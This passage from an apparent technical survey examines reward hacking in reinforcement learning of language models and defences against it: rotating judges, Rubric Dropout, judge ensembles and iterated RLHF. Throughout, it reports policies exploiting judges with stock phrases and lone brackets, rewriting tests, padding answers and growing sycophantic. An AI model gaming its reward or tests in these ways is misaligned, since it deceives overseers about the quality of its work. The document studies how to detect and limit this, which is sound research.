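These results support the premise, but they also suggest that rewarding a shortcut only half the time would delay it rather than prevent it. No shortcut with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in the main runs, but this may reflect the length of the runs rather than a safe level of exposure. The runs lasted only 300 steps, and 1.92 rewards per step add up to 576 over that time, well within the range of totals that other shortcuts needed.

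The number of rewards needed also depends on how much each one changes the policy. All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, where few responses in a group earned any reward, so an accepted shortcut received about 2.6 times the advantage it got on easy problems. Judges of open-ended text usually give graded scores, so the exact counts are unlikely to apply to them.

A more serious objection is that a policy could learn a general habit of exploitation and apply it to shortcuts that training never rewarded. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to game the rewards for code and found that it also became more sycophantic, although training had not directly rewarded sycophancy.

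How well a hack generalises depends partly on how simple it is. A complex hack, such as an exact sequence of moves that triggers a bug in a video game, exploits a peculiar detail of one scoring system. It is useless elsewhere, so training on more varied tasks makes a model less likely to learn it, much as more data reduces overfitting. A simple hack is a short strategy that works on many tasks, such as a coding model editing the tests that its program is supposed to pass.

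Varied training offers less protection against simple hacks, because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions. If flattering the reader is simpler than giving good advice and earns at least as much reward, a policy that gives good advice is only temporarily stable, and enough further training will probably turn it into one that flatters. A changing objective should therefore work best against complex hacks, such as a stock phrase that one reward model overrates. Length and flattery are harder to remove because many judges reward them.

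### Withdrawing the reward in time

Blocking one shortcut may only lead to another. Lyu and colleagues repeated two of their runs with a rule that blocked the original winning shortcut from the start. A different shortcut took hold in each, only 10 steps later than the original in one run and 20 in the other. A defence that removes shortcuts one at a time may therefore have to keep doing so.

It is also hard to know when to change the objective. With CHERRL's planted biases, hacking began as early as step 68 and as late as step 478, so a schedule with changes frequent enough to address the earliest case would change the objective many times before the latest one began.

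A late change may not work because of how GRPO compares responses. Suppose half of a policy's responses contain a stock phrase, and the judge stops rewarding it. Responses with and without the phrase now earn the same on average, so the reward no longer favours either kind. The new judge would have to penalise the phrase to remove it. But if every response in the group contains the phrase, they all lose the same amount, and the penalty disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. The policy can unlearn the phrase only if it still produces some responses without it.

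In one of Lyu and colleagues' runs, the judge accepted a second shortcut more often than the one the policy was using. But the policy had stopped producing the second shortcut, and it kept using the first. A policy could stop producing honest work in the same way, and might then keep using a shortcut even if the judge accepted honest work more often.

A shortcut that disappears may come back. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes coding policies that tried to cheat by rewriting tests, failed, went back to solving the problems, and later cheated successfully by rewriting tests. The cheating subsided after failed attempts rather than a change of objective, so the case is only loosely comparable. Still, it is a reason not to treat a temporary fall in cheating as proof that a defence has worked.

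### Keeping the reward for quality

A random change can remove the reward for good work as easily as the reward for a shortcut. The boric acid answer that was scored earlier met criteria worth 15 of 25 points, for a reward of 0.60. If a random draw drops the first two criteria, worth 5 points each, the same answer earns 5 of 15 points, or 0.33, and the policy gets no credit at that step for two correct pieces of chemistry.

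Yang and colleagues show that dropping criteria at random only rescales the average advantage, measured before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Real quality is therefore still rewarded on average, as the third premise requires. The same calculation applies to shortcuts, so they are still rewarded on average too.

Responsive changes can be more selective, but they can overshoot. If a policy adds needless medical warnings and developers respond by penalising warnings, they will also penalise answers that need a warning. A judge that keeps looking for faults may teach the policy to write defensively, or it may interpret prompts so strangely that no ordinary answer can satisfy it. Adding a new reward is also risky, as in OpenAI's sycophantic update. If a task is impossible, honest work earns no reward whichever judge is used.

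### Errors that judges share

Changing judges helps only if the next judge gives less credit to the shortcut that the last one overrated. Lyu and colleagues tested this directly for their maths shortcuts by measuring how often different judges accepted the same useless answers on 471 problems:

| Judge | Accepts a lone "{" | Accepts "Thought process:" |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 63% | 61% |
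| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 13% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 69% | 86% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 84.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 1.5% |
| xVerify-0.5B | at most 0.4% | at most 0.4% |

If training alternated equally between R1-Distill-Verifier and Qwen2.5-7B, the judges would still accept the bracket 66% of the time and the phrase about 74%. Replacing an old judge with a larger, newer one would not necessarily help either, since Qwen3.6 accepts the bracket more often than any other judge in the table.

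Alternating Qwen3.6 with Qwen3.8 would cut acceptance of the bracket to about 42%, but using Qwen3.8 alone would cut it to zero. Alternation makes sense when all the available judges have serious but different flaws. If one judge is clearly better, mixing in a worse one brings back the worse one's errors.

For open-ended text, the most worrying evidence is the refusal trick that Liu and colleagues found, which fooled two judges that had not been used to reward the policy. If training had switched to one of them partway through, the trick would probably still have earned high rewards. The training judge had learned from one of the two, so judges with separate origins might share fewer errors, but developers would have to test this.

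### Fast changes follow the average reward

In a small example, two judges alternate. Judge A overrates shortcut *a*, judge B overrates shortcut *b*, and both overrate shortcut *s*.

| Response | Reward from A | Reward from B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut *a* | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Shortcut *b* | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Shared shortcut *s* | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Honest work | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Suppose that training picks one of the judges at random at each step. Let J_A and J_B be the average rewards that the current policy would earn from each judge, and let η be the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. A basic policy update moves the policy's weights by η times the gradient of J_A or J_B, the direction in which that reward rises fastest. Since each judge is equally likely, the expected update is

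½η∇J_A + ½η∇J_B = η∇(½J_A + ½J_B)

The right-hand side is the update for a fixed objective that averages the two judges. If the steps are small, the policy hardly moves between changes of judge, so the individual updates add up to nearly the same path as training on the average.

GRPO's advantages behave the same way. In a group with one response of each kind, the mean reward is 1.175 under either judge. Shortcut *a* has advantages of +0.825 under A and −1.175 under B, which average to −0.175. Shortcut *b* also averages −0.175, while honest work averages +0.025 and *s* averages +0.325. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change this comparison, because the standard deviation is the same under both judges. If the standard deviations differed, the division would give more influence to the judge whose scores were closer together.

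Fast alternation therefore defeats *a* and *b*, which average 1 against 1.2 for honest work, but it cannot defeat *s*. Suppose each step multiplies every response's share of the policy's output by exp(0.01 × reward), then rescales the shares to total 100%. Starting from equal shares, 1,000 steps of fast alternation leave *s* with 94% of the output and honest work with 5%. Without *s*, honest work would have 79% after 1,000 steps and 96% after 2,000.

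A fixed average of A and B would give the same results, so the protection against *a* and *b* comes from combining two judges with different errors, and switching between them adds nothing on average. Rubric Dropout lacks even the benefit of combining judges, because its random draws average out to essentially the original rubric. Any benefit must come from the noise the draws add, which is greatest for responses whose advantage depends on a single criterion. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, quality still fell after its peak, though less than without dropout.

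### Slow changes let the policy follow each judge

If each judge stays in place for a long time, the policy has time to adapt to it. Suppose A has been the judge for so long that shortcut *a* makes up 97% of the output and the other three responses make up 1% each. Training then switches to B:

| Steps since the switch | *a* | *b* | *s* | Honest work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
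| 200 | 53% | 30% | 11% | 6% |
| 400 | 3% | 83% | 11% | 3% |
| 600 | 0% | 94% | 5% | 1% |

The policy replaces *a* with *b*, and honest work never exceeds 7%. Switching back to A would move the policy from *b* to *a* again, as long as it still occasionally produced *a*. If *b* had disappeared under the first judge, the policy would move to *s* instead of *b*. The result of training would depend on which judge came last and which responses the policy still produced.

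With blocks of only 10 steps, *a* gains about 8% relative to honest work under A and then loses about 11% under B, so it declines slightly each cycle. The objective has to change quickly compared with the time a shortcut takes to spread. But the faster it changes, the more closely training resembles training on a fixed average of A and B.

### Why unpredictable rewards work on people

Unpredictable assessment is an old defence against gaming. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) traces the idea to at least 1830, when Jeremy Bentham argued that candidates for the civil service would study every part of a subject if they did not know which part the test would cover. Critics of published hospital targets in England have also drawn a comparison with unseen exams.

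Ederer and colleagues examined the idea with a mathematical model. An employer wants a worker to divide effort between two tasks, but one task is easier for the worker, and only the worker knows which. If the employer announces a simple pay formula that treats the tasks equally, the worker puts all the effort into the easier one. The employer can instead commit to choosing the formula by a fair coin toss after the worker has done the work:

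pay = α + βx₁ + kβx₂, or pay = α + βx₂ + kβx₁

Here x₁ and x₂ are measured performance on the tasks, α is a fixed payment, β sets the strength of the incentive, and k, which is less than 1, is the relative weight of the less rewarded task. A worker who dislikes risk will put some effort into both tasks to avoid a bad outcome. As long as the worker does some of each, the gap between the two efforts is

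gap = log[(λ − k)/(1 − kλ)] / [rβ(1 − k)]

where λ is how many times more costly effort is on the harder task, and r measures the worker's aversion to risk. If the harder task costs 20% more, only the chosen task counts (k = 0) and β is 1, the model gives these efforts:

| Aversion to risk, r | Effort on easier task | Effort on harder task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
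| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

A worker with no aversion to risk ignores the harder task completely, just as under the announced formula. The coin toss balances effort only because a risk-averse worker would accept lower average pay in return for less uncertainty.

The analogy with training fails here, because a standard policy update increases average reward without accounting for risk. A shortcut that earns a reward of 2 half the time and 0 the other half counts the same as one that always earns 1. The worker must also choose before a single coin toss, whereas policy updates add up the results of thousands of draws and do not depend on predicting the next one.

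Developers could make the reward more cautious, for example by using the lower of the two judges' scores. In the two-judge example, *a* and *b* would then receive zero, which would discourage them more than averaging the scores does. But this objective is fixed, and *s* would still receive 1.5, compared with 1.2 for honest work.

Even for people, secrecy has drawbacks. The employer must pay the worker for the added risk. Ederer and colleagues also prove that a transparent contract is better in several situations, including when the employer knows which task is easier, when the worker is not risk-averse enough, and when the employer does not much mind unbalanced effort.

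### Memory and new information

Responsive variation can lower the average reward of a particular shortcut, which random variation cannot do. This works best if the judge keeps a record of past hacks. Otherwise, a judge that has switched from penalising shortcut *a* to penalising shortcut *b* may start rewarding *a* again, and the policy can return to it. A record lets the judge keep penalising *a* while it deals with *b*, so the policy has to find a new shortcut each time.

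The record of earlier hacks also gives the judge an advantage over the policy, because the judge can compare a response with detailed examples, while the policy keeps only the changes that past rewards made to its weights. Those changes favour whatever worked before, which the judge may now recognise. The advantage is smaller against a simple, general strategy such as flattery, which can take many forms that don't resemble the recorded examples.

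Someone still has to decide what belongs in the record. If the judge in the two-judge example learned to give *a* and *b* no reward, the policy would switch to *s*. Cutting the reward for *s* from 1.5 to 1.1 would make honest work the policy's best choice, but the developers would have to know that *s* is worth less than honest work. They couldn't learn this from the judges' scores, because both judges rank *s* higher.

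The kinds of variation differ in the information they use. Random variation adds no new information about quality. It amounts to treating the choice of judge as uncertain and maximising the average reward across the possible judges, which works only if those that rate honest work properly carry enough weight. Planned stages use what the developers knew when they made the plan. Responsive changes can add new information during training, but only from a source that recognises the error, such as a person, a stronger judge or a factual check.

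Reliable evidence about what people want arrives much more slowly than scores from a judge, especially in borderline cases where only a person can decide whether a response is a hack. A policy can get as many scores as the computing budget allows, and each can guide it towards the judge's mistakes. Training an opponent to search for flaws can produce more suspicious examples, but it does not show which of them are bad. Without an outside check, the judge and the policy could adapt to each other and overlook the same part of the task.

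The judge may need much less information than the policy has, because recognising a bad answer is often easier than writing a good one. A few labelled examples of flattery might teach a capable judge to recognise many other forms of it. Responsive variation depends heavily on this kind of generalisation, because people can label only a tiny fraction of the policy's responses.

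## Changing the objective at random

Random variation is the easiest way to change an objective, because it requires no new labels and no knowledge of which shortcut the policy has found. Rubric Dropout, which Yang and colleagues introduced in August 2026, changes one line of the reward calculation. It is named after dropout, an older technique that switches off random units of a neural network during training so that the network cannot rely on any one of them.

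### How Rubric Dropout works

At each training step, the method does the following for every prompt:

1. It picks a random fraction f of the rubric's criteria, usually 30% or 50%, to ignore, but always keeps at least three.
2. The judge marks each response against the whole rubric, as usual.
3. The reward is the weighted fraction met among the criteria that remain.
4. GRPO compares the responses using those rewards.

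The method draws again each time the prompt comes up. The judge marks every criterion anyway, so dropout requires no extra judging, and developers can still record the full score. Evaluation always uses the full rubric.

All responses to a prompt must share the same draw. Suppose the policy writes the boric acid answer twice, word for word. If the first copy's draw removes the two 5-point criteria that the answer meets, its reward falls to 0.33, as calculated earlier. If the second copy's draw removes the two 4-point criteria that the answer fails, it earns 15 of 17 points, or 0.88. GRPO would then reinforce the second copy and discourage the first, although the text is identical.

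### What the draws do to the advantage

For any response, let c be a criterion's contribution to the response's lead over its group. This is the criterion's weight, multiplied by 1 if the response meets it or 0 if not, minus the share of the group that meets it:

c = weight × (met − share of the group that meets it)

With the full rubric, the response's lead is the sum of these contributions. Dropout multiplies each one by a random number m, which is 0 with probability f and 1 otherwise. The average of m is 1 − f and its variance is f(1 − f). If the draws are independent,

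average lead = (1 − f) × (sum of all c)

variance of the lead = f(1 − f) × (sum of all c²)

The first formula is the rescaling mentioned earlier. The variance depends on squared contributions, so it is largest when one criterion accounts for most of the lead.

Consider a group of four responses. Only response A meets a criterion worth 8 points, and only response B meets eight other criteria worth 1 point each. The remaining two responses meet none of these nine. A gains 8 × (1 − ¼) = 6 from its own criterion and loses ¼ on each of the eight it misses, for a lead of 4. B gains ¾ on each of its eight and loses 2 on A's criterion, also for a lead of 4. With half the criteria dropped:

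| Response | Lead, full rubric | Average lead | Sum of c² | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (one large criterion) | 4 | 2 | 36.5 | 9.1 | 3.0 |
| B (eight small criteria) | 4 | 2 | 8.5 | 2.1 | 1.5 |

Dropout makes updates noisier, which slows learning, but it might slow broad improvement less than it slows the learning of a shortcut that exploits one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

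They have good reason to be cautious, because a total lead grows in proportion to the number of draws, while its standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. After 100 draws, A's total lead is about 200, give or take 30, and B's is 200, give or take 15. The science runs went through 29,418 prompts about 1.3 times in 600 steps, or roughly 64 prompts per step, each with its own draw. A shortcut that works on most prompts would therefore get 100 draws in about two steps, and most of the noise would cancel.

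The formulas also leave out GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, which matters a good deal in this example. Yang and colleagues mention the omission but do not work through its effects. With the full rubric, A and B both have an advantage of +1 after the division. With half the criteria dropped, A averages +0.46 and B +1.01. The division magnifies B's lead when a draw removes A's criterion, because the remaining scores are close together, and shrinks it when a draw keeps A's criterion, because the scores are far apart. Dropout can therefore favour broad leads on average, as well as making narrow ones noisier.

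Whether that helps depends on what the criteria measure. If A's criterion is "tells the patient to call an ambulance", dropout weakens the reward for the most important sentence in the answer. B may also be the shortcut, as it would be if a template of tidy headings satisfied all eight of its criteria.

### Results with dropout

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical and science rubrics that averaged 27 to 30 criteria. GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the reference judge. They tested the medical policies on the hardest part of HealthBench and the science policies on ResearchQA, a benchmark of scholarly questions. The late score in the table is the reference judge's average from steps 400 to 600, after the decline has begun.

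| Model and subject | Peak, no dropout | Peak, 50% | Late, no dropout | Late, 30% | Late, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 31.2 | 31.5 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 69.8 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 27.9 | 28.8 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 63.4 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 19.8 | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 52.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

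Dropout raised the late score in eleven of the twelve comparisons and left it unchanged in the other, but it only slowed the decline. In science at 8B, quality fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 without dropout and 16.4 points with 50% dropout.

At step 600, the training judge scored the two policies almost the same, crediting 89.5% of the science test criteria without dropout and 88.3% with it. The reference judge credited 46.0% without dropout and 53.4% with it. The largest gains were on criteria that require analysis, such as comparison criteria, where the share met was 41.9% without dropout and 55.9% with it. By step 600, every science response from the policy trained without dropout ran to the length limit, and most of the text was repeated headers and placeholder lists.

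Nearly every figure comes from a single training run. The exception is the 4B medical policy with 50% dropout, which Yang and colleagues trained twice, getting late scores of 26.2 and 23.1. The second score is no better than the 23.2 without dropout. Chance differences between runs can evidently be as large as any of the medical gains, although the 7-point gain in science at 8B is harder to attribute to chance.

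The same uncertainty applies to the choice of f. In medicine at 8B, the late score was 28.2 without dropout, 28.7 with 20% dropout, 29.2 with 30%, 28.5 with 40%, 30.1 with 50% and 27.7 with 60%. The benefit disappeared at 60%, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes an answer good. Noise cannot explain the loss, since f(1 − f) is 0.24 at both 40% and 60%. Reweighting the criteria with a method called POW3R, instead of dropping any, scored 27.0.

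Dropout might also just postpone the collapse. To check, Yang and colleagues continued the 8B runs to two full passes through the data, and the policies trained with 50% dropout stayed ahead in both subjects. They also compared the runs at points where the training judge gave equal amounts of false credit, and dropout was usually slightly ahead. This second comparison is weak evidence because the training judge gives nearly the same total credit in every run, so equal false credit almost guarantees equal quality.

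### A separate test, and a fixed alternative

Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, tested dropout on Qwen3-4B with a different training judge, GPT-4.1 mini. They compared it with a method of their own that never changes the objective. It sorts criteria into categories such as factual reliability and communication style, standardises the scores in each category within the group, and gives every category equal weight. A policy then gains less by piling up points in whichever category has the most criteria. Each cell gives the peak and then the late score:

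| Benchmark | Ordinary rubric reward | 50% dropout | Balanced categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 70.8, 67.4 | 72.7, 69.5 | 74.3, 72.5 |
| ResearchQA (science) | 80.0, 79.6 | 81.8, 81.4 | 83.5, 83.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 43.9, 40.7 | 47.5, 45.0 | 55.6, 49.7 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 55.2, 53.8 | 57.4, 55.3 | 56.8, 55.7 |

Dropout helped on all four benchmarks. One of them, GPQA Diamond, uses multiple-choice questions with known answers, so a biased reference judge can't explain the gain there. But dropout raised peak scores by about as much as late scores. On ResearchQA, quality hardly fell even without dropout, so preventing a late collapse can't explain the improvement of nearly 2 points. Perhaps dropout makes rubric training somewhat better throughout, for example by favouring broad leads.

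The fixed method did better than dropout in chat and science and about as well in medicine. Much of what dropout achieves may therefore come from spreading the reward across criteria, which doesn't require randomness. Xia and colleagues suggest combining the two methods.

### Stopping at the peak instead

A developer who can see quality peak can stop training there. In science at 8B, this worked far better than dropout. The policy trained without dropout peaked at 67.5, while the one trained with 50% dropout finished near 53. Combining the two adds little, because 50% dropout raised the peak by only about 1 point on average across the six settings in the first table.

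Finding the peak doesn't have to be very expensive. With roughly 64 prompts per step and 16 responses to each, the training judge graded about 20,000 science responses between quality checks. In each check, the reference judge graded 703 responses at 20 times the price per token. If the texts are of similar length, a check would cost about as much as 14,000 grades from the training judge, which is less than the training judge costs between checks.

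The peak also depends on how quality is measured, which is a harder problem. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes training Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and then scoring it in two ways with the same judge. Its score on HealthBench's own detailed rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on criteria that physicians had agreed on, which check whether the answer gets the main decision right for the patient, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When the researchers repeated the training and tracked the second score, it dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps. A developer who tracked only the first score would have kept training, although the second gave reason to stop almost at once.

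Dropout may do little about this fault. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to summing scores across criteria, which lets a policy make up for a missed emergency referral with several easy pieces of advice. A random half of the criteria is still summed in the same way. Grouping the criteria without rewording them, and giving credit only when an answer met every criterion in a group, raised the final score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 34.9. Dropout also cannot supply a criterion that the rubric lacks. *RubricArmor* (2026) similarly argues that defences that act during training leave the rubric's defects unrepaired, and proposes fixing the rubric first.

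Dropout is more useful for limiting the loss of quality when training continues past the peak. Some developers will sometimes train too long because they have no judge better than the one they train on. Others will do so because they train one policy on many subjects, and the quality of its text peaks at different times on different subjects.

### Near-duplicate criteria

Rubrics often repeat a requirement. One medical rubric concerns the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Three of its 16 criteria require the response to say, in some form, that the injury becomes uncommon after age 5, and one of those also requires a section titled "Upper Age Limit". If dropout removes one of the three, the other two still require the statement.

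If r criteria express the same requirement and dropout removes each independently with probability f, the requirement disappears from the reward only when all r are removed, which has probability f^r. For three criteria and 50% dropout, this probability is 12.5%. If the method instead removes exactly eight of the 16 criteria, the probability is 10%.

Block Dropout, also from Yang and colleagues, removes such criteria together, so the requirement disappears about half the time. Before training, a language model converts each criterion into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Criteria with similar enough numbers form a block, and the method splits any block that is too large. During training, it drops whole blocks in random order until about half of the rubric's weight is gone.

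Dropping criteria in blocks also changes the noise. If eight near-duplicate criteria each contribute ¾ to a lead and drop out separately, the sum of their squared contributions is 8 × (¾)² = 4.5. If they drop out as a block, they act like one criterion contributing 6, whose square is 36. A template that satisfies eight versions of one requirement therefore counts as broad quality under ordinary dropout, but as a single large criterion under Block Dropout.

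The criteria were highly redundant. Yang and colleagues took saved responses to eight science prompts and measured how much of the variation in reward a 50% draw removed. It removed 20%, compared with the 50% expected if the criteria had been unrelated. They estimated that using blocks would raise this to about 30%.

At the same 50% rate, Block Dropout beat ordinary dropout of separate criteria in all six combinations of subject and model size, by 0.8 to 2.8 points in the late score. The largest gain, in medicine at 4B, comes from the later of two pairs of runs, in which Block Dropout scored 25.9 and ordinary dropout 23.1. In the earlier pair, ordinary dropout scored higher, at 26.2 to 25.1. The other five comparisons were not repeated, but their consistency is some evidence for the method.

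Grouping criteria by similar wording can miss shared shortcuts. For example, a bulleted summary might satisfy "well-organized", "covers the key points" and "easy to follow", but these criteria might be put in different blocks. Grouping criteria by how often the same responses meet them would catch more of these cases, but it would also group criteria that are met together only because the answers are good.

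### Ensembles of judges

Yang and colleagues compare dropout to an ensemble, a set of judges whose scores are combined, because each draw produces a slightly different objective. But the same judge marks the criteria in every draw, so its errors remain. Ensembles of different judges are a better test of whether judges can compensate for one another's errors. They also indicate what random switching between judges could achieve, because fast switching approximates training on the average of their scores, as in the two-judge example.

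In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data, changing only the random seed. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a larger reward model in place of human raters, but also flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. They tried three ways of combining the five scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models.

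When the judges were used only to pick the best of up to 12,500 responses, quality never declined under the lowest score or the disagreement penalty, but it did under the plain average. In reinforcement learning, the lowest score and the disagreement penalty both reduced the decline without stopping it. Adding a KL penalty with a β of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably lowering the final quality. With a single reward model, stopping the decline required a β of 0.2, which did noticeably lower the final quality.

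This setting favours ensembles because many of the errors came from random seeds and flipped labels, which affect each reward model somewhat differently. But human raters share preferences, such as for longer responses, and every reward model trained on their choices can learn them.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences and found that more varied judges worked better. They trained five language models from scratch with different seeds and turned each into several reward models. When a single reward model picked the best of several summaries, its pick beat the original policy's summary 85.3% of the time. The figure rose to 87.3% for an ensemble of reward models that shared pretraining, and to 90% for an ensemble of models pretrained separately.

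Even the more varied ensemble rewarded several shortcuts. A policy trained as a helpful assistant wrote about half of its answers as lists, although only about 8% of the responses in the preference data were lists. Rewarding summaries for quality doubled their length, while rewarding them for factual accuracy made them short and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid mistakes. Every reward model in the ensemble gave higher scores to these changes. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the reward models can all err in the same direction on responses unlike any in the preference data.

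A formula for correlated errors shows how quickly extra judges stop helping. If J judges have errors of equal variance and average correlation ρ, averaging them reduces the variance as much as averaging N independent judges would:

N = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured a correlation ρ of 0.39 among nine language models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and their answers were scored against the majority view of 100 people. At that correlation, the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent judges, and no number of similar models could be worth more than about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. These were ordinary test items, but training would push a policy towards the cases in which all the judges are wrong.

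Later work has used ensembles of language-model judges as the reward itself. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on medical rubrics with two judges from different developers. The policy scored 0.338 on HealthBench when trained on the better judge alone, 0.296 on the worse one alone, and 0.307 on their average, so adding the worse judge lowered the score. The score rose to 0.347 when training ignored the roughly 5% of responses on which the judges disagreed most. This helps only when the judges disagree, so a response that both overrate still earns its full reward.

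The judges' scores also cannot reveal an error that all the judges make, as Afrin and Shihab (2026) proved in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. Suppose that three judges each give a response 8 points. The response may be worth 8 points, or it may be worth 5, with all three judges overrating it by 3. The scores are the same in both cases, so only a measurement from outside the ensemble can distinguish them.

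## Retraining the reward model on the policy's new outputs

Retraining a reward model can supply the outside measurement that an ensemble lacks. After a policy has trained for a while, developers collect new human preferences between its current responses and fit a new reward model to them. Researchers call the repeated procedure *iterated RLHF*, where RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Each round has four steps:

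1. Sample pairs of responses from the current policy.
2. Ask people which response in each pair is better.
3. Train a reward model on the new comparisons, usually together with the old ones.
4. Train the policy against the new reward model.

Retraining the reward model on the policy's new outputs is a form of responsive variation, because those outputs determine what people compare. Each round adds information about the responses the policy now writes, which a random change to the objective would not. Suppose a reward model scores a flattering answer 3.0 and a frank one 1.0, so it predicts that people will prefer the flattering answer 88% of the time. If people compare many such pairs and pick the flattering answer only 30% of the time, the retrained model will score it about 0.85 below the frank one.

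The old data may contain very little about a shortcut that was rare before training. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) illustrates this with three responses. The first is worth 1 point and the other two are worth nothing. People have compared the first with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that single comparison has a 27% chance of favouring the third response. If it does, a reward model that fits the data exactly would score the third response infinitely higher than the first, and the policy would learn to produce it.

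Zhu and colleagues address this by softening the labels in the existing data, but collecting new comparisons would be more direct. In 1,000 new comparisons between the first and third responses, people would pick the first about 731 times, which implies a score gap close to the true value of 1. However, the policy must still produce both responses, because if it writes only the third, every new pair compares that response with itself.

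### Early experiments with fresh feedback

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) tested the value of fresh comparisons on Atari games and simulated robots. Raters compared one- to two-second video clips, and the reward model learned from their choices while the policy trained. In a separate test, the researchers gathered all the comparisons at the start. They used simulated raters that always chose the clip with the higher true reward, so human error could not affect the result.

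Policies trained on early comparisons alone did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies. The reward model had learned only part of what the game rewards, and the policy then reached situations that the early clips did not cover.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applied the loop to language models with 52 billion parameters. They updated the models roughly weekly for about five weeks, while crowd workers chatted with them and chose between pairs of responses. Each round, the researchers mixed the new comparisons with the old ones and trained a new reward model and a new policy. They expected this to help because the reward models were least reliable among high-scoring responses, which were scarce in the original data.

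To separate the effect of newer data from that of more data, Bai and colleagues trained two policies on about 44,000 comparisons each. One used only comparisons of responses from the initial model. The other used equal parts from the initial model, from best-of-n sampling, in which a reward model picks the best of several responses, and from the weekly policies. Crowd workers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. The weekly updates may not fully explain this preference, since a third of the mixture came from best-of-n sampling. Bai and colleagues also suspect that their crowd workers improved during the project.

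The policies improved but still exploited the reward models, and crowd workers rated their responses lower than the reward models predicted. Responses also became harder to tell apart. The final reward model agreed with crowd workers on 74% of test comparisons from the initial model, but on only 67% of those from the weekly policies.

### A prediction for several rounds

Gao and colleagues used their formula for a single run, R(d) = d(a − b log d), to predict the effect of retraining. If k rounds cover a total distance d, each covers d/k and adds

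(d/k) × (a − b log(d/k))

Multiplying by k gives the total:

R(d) = d(a − b log(d/k)) = d(a − b log d + b log k)

Compared with a single run over the same distance, retraining adds b × d × log k. Each round has the same peak as a single run, so the overall peak is k times as far from the starting policy and k times as high. For a = 1 and b = 0.5:

| Rounds k | Distance at peak | Quality gained at peak | Quality gained at d = 2.72 |
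|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.72 | 1.36 | 1.36 |
| 2 | 5.44 | 2.72 | 2.30 |
| 4 | 10.87 | 5.44 | 3.24 |
| 8 | 21.75 | 10.87 | 4.19 |

With four rounds of retraining, the policy gains more than twice as much quality as in the single run while moving no further from its starting point, and four times as much if it continues to the new peak.

The prediction assumes that a and b stay the same in every round, which requires each new reward model to guide the policy as well as the first one did. Bai and colleagues measured lower accuracy on later responses, which is a reason to doubt this. The prediction also assumes that distances add up across rounds, with each round starting where the last one stopped.

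The formula also cannot hold for very short rounds. Its slope is infinite at zero, so restarting the curve more often always appears to help. In the last column of the table, each doubling of the number of rounds adds 0.94, so a thousand rounds would give a gain of about 10.7 over the same short distance. Gao and colleagues expect the prediction to fail beyond some number of rounds, but did not measure where. Retraining also leaves *a* unchanged, so it does not recover the quality that a policy fails to gain by optimising for noise in the scores.

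### Four rounds in an experiment

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF on a 410-million-parameter policy. A 7-billion-parameter reward model served as the reference judge and stood in for human raters. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 prompts, trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model, and then trained the policy for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty. They used eight random seeds for every configuration except one, which had four, so their results depend less on chance than most of the single-run comparisons of Rubric Dropout.

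They varied three choices:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Preference data | Latest round only; a fixed-size sample from all rounds; all rounds pooled |
| Reward | Latest reward model; average score of all the reward models; their lowest score; one model with their averaged weights |
| Starting policy | The original policy; the last round's policy; a blend of earlier weights |

In the first round, the reference score collapsed and became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the original policy kept a positive score at that divergence, however the researchers combined the data. Pooling all the comparisons worked best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200.

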